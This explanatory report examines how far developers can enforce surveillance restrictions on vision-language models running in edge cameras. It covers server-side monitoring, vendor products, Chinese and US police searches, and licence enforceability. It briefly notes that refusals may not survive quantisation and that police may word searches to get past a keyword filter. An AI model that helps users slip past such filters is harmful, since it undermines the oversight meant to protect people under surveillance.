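# Enforcing usage policies when vision-language models run on edge hardware

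## What changes when the camera runs the model itself

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text, or matches pictures to written descriptions. At first, most people used VLMs over the internet, sending a picture to the developer's servers and getting an answer back. Smaller VLMs now run on edge devices, which are cameras, recorders, phones and small local computers that do the computation themselves. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

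A model's acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses, often including some kinds of surveillance, that a licence or contract makes binding on the user. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see what customers request and cut off those who break the rules. It can't see those requests when the model runs inside someone else's camera. Four other restraints are still available: the licence terms themselves, refusals (a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests), hardware attestation (a signed report of which software a device has loaded) and export rules.

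### From a frame to an answer

Suppose an operator types "Is anyone lying on the ground?" and a camera supplies a frame of 640 by 640 pixels. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides the work among a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder cuts the frame into square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels on a side, a common size, this frame yields 1,600 of them. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its surroundings. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a small network then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so 1,600 patches would become 400 tokens.

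These tokens join the words of the question in a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them, in the preceding Qwen model, as entering the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model then generates text as usual. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. For video, the software samples frames, and Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp before each group of frames so that an answer can include the time of an event.

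Older "smart" cameras run a detector with a fixed list of categories. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) used a typical one, with 80 categories such as "person", "backpack" and "suitcase". The software could raise five kinds of event: a person enters, a person leaves, the number of people changes, an object appears, or an object disappears. Such a detector labels a marcher with a placard as "person". To make it find placards, an engineer has to collect labelled pictures, retrain the detector and install the new version, whereas with a VLM the operator only has to change the prompt.

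Some VLMs output a similarity score instead of text. They turn the whole image into one vector, *v*, and a phrase into another, *t*, and compare the two, commonly by taking the cosine of the angle between them, *v·t* ÷ (|*v*||*t*|). An operator can set an alarm for any frame that scores above a threshold, or rank a month of footage by its match to "man with a red umbrella". These scoring models are closely related to VLMs that generate text. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), for example, describes one built on Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model, with the layer that outputs text removed. This matters for enforcement because a refusal is a piece of text, and a scoring model returns only a number, whether the phrase is "person holding a protest sign" or "delivery van".

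### What counts as a surveillance use

The operator supplies the instruction, so the system's purpose is no longer fixed at the factory. Jetson AI Lab's *Live VLM WebUI*, a test page for Nvidia's small Jetson computers, comes with eight ready-made instructions. They include identifying visible safety hazards, describing a scene for a visually impaired person, and describing the facial expressions and emotions of the people in view. An operator can switch from detecting hazards to reading emotions without changing the camera or the model file. The page can also take video from networked security cameras, a feature still in beta.

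"Surveillance use" here means using a camera and a model to record who people are, where they go, whom they meet or what they are like. It can be legal, as when a court authorises the tracking of a suspect. Much of what these systems do is legal and involves no surveillance. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) tests crop-disease diagnosis on a Jetson board. 智东西's *英伟达发布全新机器人计算机* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on Nvidia's newest entry-level board, lists home-cleaning robots and delivery drones among the intended products. Restrictions on surveillance must not block these uses, which is difficult when they run on the same boards and models as surveillance.

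### Why the model fits

A model's parameters are numbers, and the memory they need is roughly

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes.

A model with four billion parameters takes 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common release format. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, reduces this to 2 GB at 4 bits. The Jetson Orin Nano, an entry-level edge board, has 8 GB of memory and its operating system needs some of that, so the 16-bit model would not fit, while the 4-bit weights would take a quarter of the memory. 智东西 reports that the board's successor, due in the first half of 2027, will also have 8 GB. Nvidia advertises it for open models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

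In practice, models use somewhat more memory than the formula gives. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports memory figures for two compact VLMs, and Google's estimates for Gemma 4, its open-weight model family, include a 20% allowance for overhead.

| Model | Parameters | Bits | Formula | Reported memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 0.5 billion | 16 | 1.0 GB | about 1.0 GiB (Erol) |
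| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion | 4 | 2.5 GB | 2.9 GB (Google) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4 | 4.0 GB | 4.5 GB (Google) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.6 billion | 4 | 3.8 GB | about 4.5 GiB (Erol) |

The Gemma names are misleading about memory use. "E2B" refers to 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, but the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) puts the total at 5 billion, because the model also stores large lookup tables. The text and images in use need further memory. However, Google offers a phone version of E2B, with some parameters at only 2 bits, that loads in about 1.1 GB. Scoring models can be even smaller. *LQA* (2026) reports between 185 and 296 MB for quantised configurations of one.

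Without quantisation, a model may not fit in the device's memory. *EdgeVLN* (2026) describes an attempt to run a 16 GB navigation model on a larger Jetson board. Only 20 of the model's 28 main blocks stayed in memory, and the board had to fetch the rest from storage for every token. The 4-bit version completed nearly as many test routes as the original (57.5% against 57.7%). Using fewer bits also tends to speed up answers, since the processor has to read the language model's weights from memory for each token it generates. In *PlantVLM-Edge*, quantisation roughly halved the size of Qwen3-VL-2B's weights and made it generate text 2.14 times as fast.

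Many suitable models are available. Qwen3-VL and the newer Qwen3.5 both come in 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions and appear in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) selected Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and SmolVLM2-2.2B as suitable for local use in a robot-safety test.

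These models are slow and make mistakes. On the 8 GB Jetson, Jetson AI Lab measured 7 to 8 seconds per frame for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the generation before Gemma 4. That is too slow to catch a pickpocket, but it yields at least 450 descriptions an hour, which is plenty for a crowd that stands in a square all afternoon. Erol tested accuracy by asking two models whether an object plainly visible in a picture was absent. On one set of photographs, SmolVLM2-500M wrongly answered yes in every trial, and the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 14%. The models differ in size, precision and design, so the test can't show which difference caused the gap. It suggests, though, that a log from a very small model will contain confident false statements about the people in it.

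### The privacy case for local processing

Privacy is a good reason to run the model in the camera. A camera that relies on a cloud service sends pictures of passers-by to another company, which may store them, leak them or hand them over. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats images of identifiable people as personal data and requires operators to collect and process no more than they need. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues designed their system around that rule. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, ran the 80-category detector on an add-on chip and discarded each frame immediately afterwards. A language model on the same board received only labels such as "person entered" and turned them into a one- or two-sentence alert, which was the only data that left the device.

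An architecture in which no picture crosses the network is a stronger safeguard than a cloud company's contractual promise, but it protects people against outsiders much more than against the operator. The Austrian system limited what the operator could learn in two ways. Its detector had a short list of categories, and a fixed instruction told the language model not to infer intent or emotion. Replacing the detector with a VLM removes the first limit, because the model now works from the picture itself. The second limit is a few lines of text that whoever administers the device can rewrite. A text log entry such as "woman, about 30, green jacket, sign about rents, 14:02" can also be personal data, even if nobody kept the frame.

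Local processing also keeps the developer out, along with every other outsider.

### What the developer loses

In API-level monitoring, the developer inspects requests and answers on its own servers and can block a request or close an account. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. The customer registers, usually pays, and receives a key that must accompany every request. Each frame, instruction and answer passes through the developer's servers, which can log it with the key and the time. A classifier, a second model trained to recognise forbidden uses, scores this traffic. The log can reveal patterns that a single request does not. "Describe the people in this image" is innocuous on its own, but ten thousand such requests from one account, all from the same viewpoint above a public square and all asking about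 placards, suggest surveillance of protests. If the score is high enough, the server can withhold the answer. Staff can then disable the key, which cuts off every camera that uses it.

Live VLM WebUI shows how easily a user can avoid these controls. To use a cloud service, the user enters its address and an API key, but they can instead point the page at a local model on the same machine without a key from any developer.

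A model on a device that may be offline runs without an account, although a website may have asked for one before the download. A log exists only if the device keeps one, and then the operator holds it. A device maker could build a misuse classifier into the camera, but its warnings would reach nobody outside, and someone with full control of the device could delete it. The only blocking left is whatever refusals the model itself produces, and experiments would have to show whether those persist after quantisation. Bans are no longer possible because there is no key to revoke, so the copy keeps working for as long as the hardware does.

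Many edge cameras connect to a network, if only for software updates. A device maker that requires customers to log in to its management service can rebuild several of these steps, and it then gains some of the lost power. The model's developer still sees only what the maker shares. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* commits Google to "monitoring downstream model usage". Google can count downloads and look at the modified versions that people publish, but it cannot inspect an instruction typed into a disconnected camera.

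Server-side monitoring is imperfect too, because a developer that can see a request may still misread its purpose. A safety officer worried about a crowd crush and a police unit building a file could both ask the model to count the people in a square.

### OpenAI's terms for the Pentagon

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, but only through the cloud and not on edge devices. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says cloud-only deployment makes these red lines "more enforceable" because it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers. It also says it could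 terminate the contract if the government broke it.

OpenAI says it keeps its models off edge devices because of the risk of autonomous lethal weapons. For surveillance, it relies on its safety software, the contract language and existing law. That software runs on servers where OpenAI can monitor and update it, so the surveillance promise also depends on the cloud. Contract language added on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially bought data. Intent is hard for a classifier to determine because its only evidence is the requests and answers.

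Outsiders cannot judge how well the verification works. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, but many were heavily redacted. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that clause and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

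OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) restated the restrictions in July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described them in late November as current contract terms. In principles published alongside the July statement, OpenAI mentions audit logs and misuse classifiers for high-risk deployments, but also accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

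So the agreement is good evidence of what a leading developer believes it needs to enforce a policy, but it only weakly suggests that users follow the policy. It also doesn't cover the open-weight models that OpenAI has already released. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, describes strong interest in these models among the US military and its contractors because they could run offline.

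### From the developer to the protest

Suppose a developer publishes a 4-billion-parameter VLM under terms that forbid unlawful surveillance. A device maker downloads it, quantises it to 4 bits and builds it into a street camera. An integrator, a firm that assembles and installs such systems, sells the cameras to a city, which keeps them on its own closed network. The police are the operator, the party that decides what the cameras watch for. An officer types: "If people are gathered with signs or banners, describe each person and what their sign says, and give the time."

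By evening the police have a searchable record of the people who attended a protest. The model produces descriptions rather than names, but someone can add names later by comparing the entries with a face-recognition match, a number plate or an old arrest photograph.

The model's developer has at most a record of a download. The device maker knows which model is in the camera and what its licence forbids, but it sells the same camera to warehouses and farms. The integrator knows the customer and perhaps the instruction the camera was given on the day of installation. Only the police know the current instruction, and they can change it back in under a minute. A protester can see the camera on the pole but cannot tell what instruction it has been given.

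## What surveillance products and police forces already run

Products much like the street camera in that example are already on sale. In June 2025 Hikvision, China's biggest video surveillance company, announced a recorder that finds footage from a typed description. Police in China and the United States now use this kind of search. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from marketing, government tenders and a few sets of search logs.

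### Hikvision's cameras and recorder

Hikvision calls its family of large models Guanlan. The launch notice, *Hikvision unveils Guanlan Large-Scale AI Models to power next-gen AIoT products*, describes general foundation models at the bottom, models for particular industries above them, and models for single tasks at the top.

Hikvision's DeepinViewX cameras run a Guanlan vision model on the device to guard a perimeter. The model distinguishes intruders from moving shadows and small animals, and the camera sends alarms without using a remote server. Hikvision (2025) advertises 90% fewer false alarms than "traditional AI cameras", but doesn't say which cameras it compared or how. Nothing in the announcement suggests that operators can type questions to the cameras.

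AcuSeek, a network video recorder that stores footage from many cameras, takes typed requests. Hikvision (2025) gives sample searches such as "person on a phone call" and "child carrying a backpack", and users can also write their own phrases. According to Hikvision's *DeepinMind Edge*, the model maps images and descriptions into a shared vector space, so it is one of the scoring models described earlier. AcuSeek returns matching clips and can raise an alarm when a chosen kind of person, object or event appears. Such a model can't refuse a request, so Hikvision would need a separate filter on the typed phrase to block a search for people with protest signs. Its launch announcement doesn't mention one.

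AcuSeek runs every search inside the customer's own network, according to *Hikvision introduces first AI NVR powered by large-scale language and video models*, a notice from Hikvision's US branch. The notice presents this as a privacy benefit and lists uses that include finding lost people, "tracking suspicious individuals" and "behavioral monitoring". It also claims, again without describing a test, that AcuSeek cuts 45 minutes of manual review to under 10 seconds. Hikvision charges no licensing fees, so it has no subscription to cancel if a customer misuses the recorder.

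The recorder also works with conventional cameras, including other manufacturers', so a shopping mall or a police station can add text search to cameras it installed years ago by replacing only the recorder. In September 2025, Hikvision also added AcuSeek to two of its video-management platforms, one of which accepts spoken requests (Hikvision, 2025). According to Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report*, the company launched "hundreds" of large-model products that year, some for devices and others for cloud centres.

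### Qualcomm's suite and Milestone's service

The chip company Qualcomm sells a more conversational system, the Dragonwing Intelligent Video Suite. Software on the cameras detects objects and faces and tracks people. A VLM on the camera, or on a small computer near it, turns the video into searchable records, and a language model on a local server answers questions about them. That server can be air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. One of its accelerator cards can run a model with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than the entry-level boards described earlier can hold.

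Qualcomm's sample questions include "Show me people wearing white helmet last week" and "Show the last time Marco was seen today". The helmet search could serve a safety audit. To answer the Marco question, the system needs a link between his name and his appearance, and Qualcomm doesn't explain where that link comes from. The company also lists people holding hands among the patterns users can search for.

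At least one large site uses the suite. Qualcomm describes a project at the Saudi oil company Aramco's Abqaiq facility, where guards receive intruder alerts and follow people from camera to camera. Qualcomm reports improved monitoring and safety there but gives no figures. It doesn't name the VLM or the language model, but says customers can run "custom and off-the-shelf" AI applications.

Milestone, a maker of video-management software, offers a VLM over the internet. Developers sign up for API credentials, send video clips with written prompts and pay by use. Milestone Systems' *Vision Language Model as a Service* names the base model as Nvidia's Cosmos Reason, which the company fine-tuned on anonymised video from customers. Milestone processes data in the United States and the European Union and deletes all of it within 48 hours. Deletion is good for the people in the clips, but it makes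 misuse over a long period harder to notice. If Milestone keeps no other record, it cannot review a month of requests and see that one customer has been following the same person.

| Product | Where the model runs | What a user can ask | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepinViewX | Camera | No typed requests; perimeter alarms | Guanlan, origin not disclosed |
| AcuSeek | Recorder | Search phrases; alarms | Guanlan, origin not disclosed |
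| Dragonwing suite | Camera or edge box, with a local server; cloud optional | Questions about people, objects and movements | Not named |
| Milestone VLM | Milestone's hosted service | Prompts about uploaded clips | Nvidia Cosmos Reason, fine-tuned |

None of the companies' descriptions of these products states the licence of the base model.

### Chinese police forces

The Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Chinese police are buying. It draws on procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* retells the same investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

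In one tender, the town of Yaodu in Sichuan province budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or roughly $760 per camera. Police in Datong asked for Hikvision cameras that identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. Budgets across the 12 tenders ran from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, which is small compared with the 300 billion yuan that analysts think China spent on the first generation of the network.

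These tenders are firm evidence that police want to buy AI cameras but weaker evidence that they are using VLMs, because an older detector trained for the purpose can also flag a person climbing a fence or label a coat as red. The evidence that police use text search comes from Olcott's interviews. A Hikvision executive told her that police can now type a prompt and get the footage, which the previous system could not do, and industry executives said that police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, were already saving a lot of time. These sources work in the industry that sells the equipment, but their account is consistent with AcuSeek, which went on sale the year before with this function.

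AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and a Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that some local authorities were reluctant to replace everything. Some keep their cameras and replace the servers between the cameras and the data centre with "AI PCs", which analyse the video locally. People on the street can't see this upgrade. Hikvision doesn't make these sales directly, because its distributors bid for the contracts.

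*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), covers more of the system but includes less about cameras. It draws on procurement documents, corporate filings, job advertisements and tests of AI models. The researchers tested the models for censorship by showing them 200 politically sensitive images and comparing the answers. For policing, they relied on published Chinese sources, including tenders, state media and police social media posts. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the work.

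In 2023, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, issued a tender for a platform that would draw on 2,300 video sources, spot illegally parked vehicles and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The tender didn't define which gatherings should trigger an alarm. Baidu, the Chinese search company, won the contract. The platform can pass alarms up to the district's "City Brain", a control centre that handles both city services and public security.

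Ryan and colleagues' more recent examples include language models. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that its City Brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. That month, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said that their DeepSeek system combined video feeds with other data to analyse suspects' movements. But DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, so if a police platform uses it with video, another model must first convert the images into text or records. The announcements therefore don't establish that a VLM analyses the camera footage.

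The ASPI researchers warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, that they didn't check the claims in detail, and that some of the capabilities may be propaganda. They judge generative AI in the city brains to be at a relatively early stage. Chinese police could already find protesters without VLMs. After the 2022 protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, officers traced and visited people who had covered their faces and never spoken to police. The likeliest gain from adding VLMs is that an officer can search more footage without watching it.

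### Searches by American police, and cameras in Kabul and Gujarat

The best evidence of actual use comes from the United States, where police search the network of Flock Safety, a company best known for number-plate cameras. Its "FreeForm" tool accepts plain-language descriptions of people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* reports that officers sometimes query many hundreds of cameras at once, and that some searches mention a person's race or signs of political affiliation. Corvin's *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (2026) describes 1,200 log entries in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot.

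Flock has some of the controls that a hosted service makes possible. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, says that the company records all queries and blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. The block seems inconsistent with the searches that 404 Media found, but Flock may have added it later, or officers may have found wording that gets past it. Outsiders were able to discover those searches because they were logged. With an AcuSeek recorder, the police would hold any comparable log.

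The same interface includes a watch list. An officer marks part of a city and enters a description such as "person wearing scrubs", and the system monitors the video until someone matches. Flock is also testing a tool called OS Investigate. *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 14 of the prompts WIRED examined needed no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a time period and a behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that match. WIRED worked from code exposed by Flock's login pages and could not see the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers.

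Evidence from other countries is thinner. According to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter *AI for Individual Rights*, the Taliban has installed more than 90,000 Chinese-built cameras in Kabul, and women there describe constant fear of punishment for breaking the Taliban's rules on dress and movement. Officials say the cameras have facial recognition, but the newsletter treats this as unconfirmed, and nothing in its account suggests that the cameras use a VLM. In India, police in the state of Gujarat planned a hackathon to join 80,000 cameras into one network with AI tools that scan live feeds for suspicious activity. The plan is evidence that the police wanted such a system, but they did not yet have one.

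### What typed search changes

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that VLMs remove a practical limit on surveillance. No city would pay officers to stand on every block around the clock, noting what each passer-by wears and carries, because almost nothing happens in most places most of the time. Software can do that job if it is capable, cheap and easy to instruct, and he thinks VLMs improve on older video analytics on all three counts. For example, a VLM may recognise a zebra even if its training images included none, because its training text says that zebras look like striped horses.

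Stanley estimates that Google's hosted Gemini model could analyse video for about 10 cents an hour, or about $876 a year for a camera that runs continuously. Local processing replaces the hourly charge with the price of the hardware and its electricity. Stanley's third point is that anyone can write an instruction. A homeowner could ask for an alert when the dog jumps on the couch or, just as easily, when "a Black man enters the neighborhood".

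The Chinese tenders support part of this. Districts are adding AI for small sums compared with the cost of the original network, although the price of new cameras still slows some of them. Recorders that accept old cameras reduce the need to buy new ones. They also extend surveillance to past events, because footage that a shop kept in case of theft can be searched for anyone who walked past with a placard.

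Poor accuracy limits what the operator learns, but it doesn't protect the people on camera. Stanley cites a test by the trade-research firm IPVM in which one VLM product gave some "incredibly impressive" results and some "incredibly bad" ones. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models failed in one case out of four to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. That rate may not carry over to fixed street cameras, because body-camera video is shaky and close-up, but it was measured independently, unlike the vendors' figures. Stanley worries that a tool can be good enough for people to rely on without checking, and then produce false accusations. If the models improve, he expects closer and more constant scrutiny to replace those errors.

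### Where the vendor gets its model

A company that trains its own model doesn't need anyone else's licence. Hikvision calls its Guanlan models "proprietary" and says in its annual report that it developed them. If that is right, no outside developer's acceptable use policy applies to its AcuSeek recorders. Hikvision would have to restrain its own customers, and outside pressure would have to come from governments, as with the US export listing of the company. Hikvision's claim is hard to verify, though. A company can download published weights, train them further and call the result proprietary, and a recorder that returns only video clips gives outsiders little to compare with known models.

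Vendors that build on open weights have to accept the conditions attached to them. Milestone, for example, uses Cosmos Reason, whose weights Nvidia publishes, and is unusually open about its choice. When a vendor doesn't disclose which model it uses, the developer may learn of the use only by chance, as when Meta's Llama turned up in a surveillance tool. A police force may not need a vendor at all. Hangzhou could have downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and run it on city servers or paid for a hosted copy, but ASPI's account does not specify which.

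If a vendor calls a hosted model instead, the company that runs the servers receives the requests and can cut the vendor off, even if another company developed the model. For example, a start-up that adds the Milestone VLM to its security product depends on an API key that Milestone can disable, while Nvidia, which made the underlying model, does not see the clips.

In ASPI's image tests, Ryan and colleagues reached two Chinese models, GLM and Qwen, both through their developers and through other hosting companies. GLM's response rates showed signs of censorship on the servers of its developer, Z.AI, but not on those of another host, Parasail. Qwen's response rates showed signs of censorship in English and Chinese through Alibaba, but only in Chinese through another host, Novita. The tests looked at political censorship, not surveillance requests, and the hosts may have used different settings.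 Still, the results suggest that some of the restrictions were on the developers' servers and not in the model weights. A developer that relies on server-side filters to block surveillance requests should expect to lose them when the model runs on other hardware.

Which of these cases Qualcomm's suite falls under depends on the model the customer loads. Two factories with identical cameras and servers could run models under different licences, and either could later switch models without telling Qualcomm.

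## What licences forbid and whether they bind

Suppose one of those factories runs Meta's Llama 4 and the other Google's Gemma 3. Users of each model accept a list of forbidden uses along with the licence. Neither list mentions surveillance, cameras or biometrics. Both restrict how users handle personal information, and small differences in wording determine whether a lawful police operation breaks the terms.

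### The clauses on watching people

The nearest clause in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bars users from collecting, processing or inferring "private or sensitive information about individuals", including their identity, health and demographic details, unless they have obtained the right to do so under applicable law. Where the law lets police film a public square and describe the people in it, the clause allows them to use Llama to do it. The clause is less clear in a country with no privacy law, where having "obtained the right" could mean holding a specific permission or just not breaking any rule.

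Meta forbids some other uses even when they are lawful, including military applications, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric utility, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid. Government agencies can ask for an exception to a ban, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers Gemma 3, has a similar clause on sensitive information, which again applies only when legally required consents or authorisations are missing. But the policy also forbids "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", with no reference to the law. Police with a court order could breach this clause, because the order doesn't supply the consent of the person they are tracking. Taken literally, the clause could also forbid a shopkeeper from using a camera to watch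 for thieves.

The clause appears in a list of "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". It seems more natural to read it as Google's judgement that tracking people without consent is an example of such activity, whatever the local law, but a lawyer for the police could argue that it covers only tracking that is dangerous, illegal or malicious.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are a family of licences that developers can attach to their own models. One of them, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, was released in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Henderson and Lemley (2025) mention its ban on medical advice in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. The licence also forbids using the model to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, and gives predicting crimes as an example. It makes no exception for lawful police work. On a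 plain reading, the licence would forbid using a VLM released under it for the street camera.

| Practice | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 | OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling sensitive personal data | Forbidden without a legal right | Forbidden without legally required consents | Forbidden if the data can be used to harm someone |
| Tracking or monitoring people | Not mentioned | Forbidden without their consent | Not mentioned |
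| Producing information for law enforcement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

### Llama 4's European exclusion

Under the Llama 4 policy, Meta also grants no rights in multimodal models (those that accept images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. A camera maker based in Munich therefore has no licence to build Llama 4 into its products, but a competitor based in Texas does, and according to Meta it can sell those products in Munich and customers there can use them.

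The customers benefit from an exception for end users of a product or service that incorporates the models, but it lifts only the European exclusion. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) contains a different exception, for anyone who receives Llama inside an "integrated end user product". It waives only Section 2 of the licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission from Meta. The duty to follow the use policy is in Section 1, so a police force that buys a finished camera gets no exemption from the clause on personal information.

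The exclusion names individuals and companies but not public bodies, so it is unclear whether a European police force could download the model itself. Meta's policy gives no reason for the exclusion. *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models*, a report by the Dutch news site IO+, suggests that the motive was the EU's AI Act, with its transparency and compliance rules. The exclusion does little to limit surveillance, because it depends on where the manufacturer is based and not on what the camera does.

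Few edge devices could run Llama 4 anyway. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, reports that its smaller version has 109 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 55 GB of memory. A recorder could more realistically run the 11-billion-parameter vision model from the older Llama 3.2 series. The same European exclusion applies to that model, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause on integrated products.

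### The switch to Apache 2.0

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which sets conditions on notices and attribution but doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Google told developers in its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), that they could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The change removed the ban on tracking people without their consent, among other terms. The law still limits how police can use Gemma 4, but using it illegally doesn't breach the licence.

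Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that accepts images. It too is under Apache 2.0, which Willison welcomed as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". The version he ran is 18 GB, which is too large for an entry-level board but feasible on a local server. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, which suit much smaller devices, are also under Apache 2.0.

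Competition probably explains much of this. In April 2025 Willison argued that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because it was just restrictive enough to make developers choose another model, now that Gemma 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen were serious rivals. He is one observer, but Google also stresses what developers want from a licence in its own explanation.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* still bars customers of its hosted services, where Google can see the requests, from tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and from using biometrics without legally required consent. Google no longer forbids such tracking in new models that run where it can't see the requests.

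Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified the day before Gemma 4 came out, still govern earlier versions of Gemma. A camera that runs Gemma 3 therefore remains subject to the ban on tracking until its maker installs Gemma 4 in a software update. Google couldn't easily reimpose the ban after that, because Gemma 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable rights.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

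Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that a US court would enforce the restrictive terms that some models still carry. They begin with copyright because software licences usually rely on it for enforcement. Copying a protected work is generally unlawful without the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Someone who breaks a condition can infringe the copyright even if they have never dealt with the owner.

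Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright law protects the work of human authors. The Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine made from a person's prompt, because it sees a prompt as like an instruction to a commissioned artist. A developer has similarly indirect control over weights, since the developer chooses the data and the training method, and then an automated process sets billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

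Object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, has copyright even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from model weights because object code is a translation of a program somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer may own the software that comes with a model, but users can run the same weights with other software. Henderson and Lemley are predicting how courts would rule, and they state their conclusion as a likelihood.

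Copyright might not help enforce a ban on surveillance even if it did exist. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts allow an infringement suit only over licence conditions tied to the rights that copyright grants. The courts treat other promises in a licence as ordinary contract terms. A ban on monitoring people has little to do with copying, so a court could well treat it as a contract term too.

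### Whether the downloader agreed to anything

That leaves contract law, which requires an agreement. US courts usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which users must click to accept, and the official Llama download works this way. Terms that are only posted on a website are much weaker, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats them as unenforceable. Pages with a notice beside the button saying that users accept the terms by continuing fall between the two.

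Under both Meta's and Google's terms, anyone who uses the model accepts the terms by doing so. This does little to bind people who never saw them. Henderson and Lemley point out that users regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. Somebody who downloads such a copy has no agreement with the original developer. Google defines Gemma to include copies from any source, but that definition is part of the contract, so it binds only people who have accepted it.

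### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

Even if the user clicked to accept the licence, federal copyright law can displace the state contract law that would usually enforce it (preemption). This could happen even when the contract covers something that has no copyright. The reasoning is that Congress left some things free for everyone to use, and private contracts shouldn't be able to take them back.

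Henderson and Lemley describe two forms of preemption. In the first, the Copyright Act expressly bars state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts look for an extra element that makes the claim different in kind from infringement. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit in effect treated the agreement itself as that element, so contract claims nearly always survive preemption there. The Second Circuit disagreed in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court rejected its claim because it amounted to an attempt to control copying.

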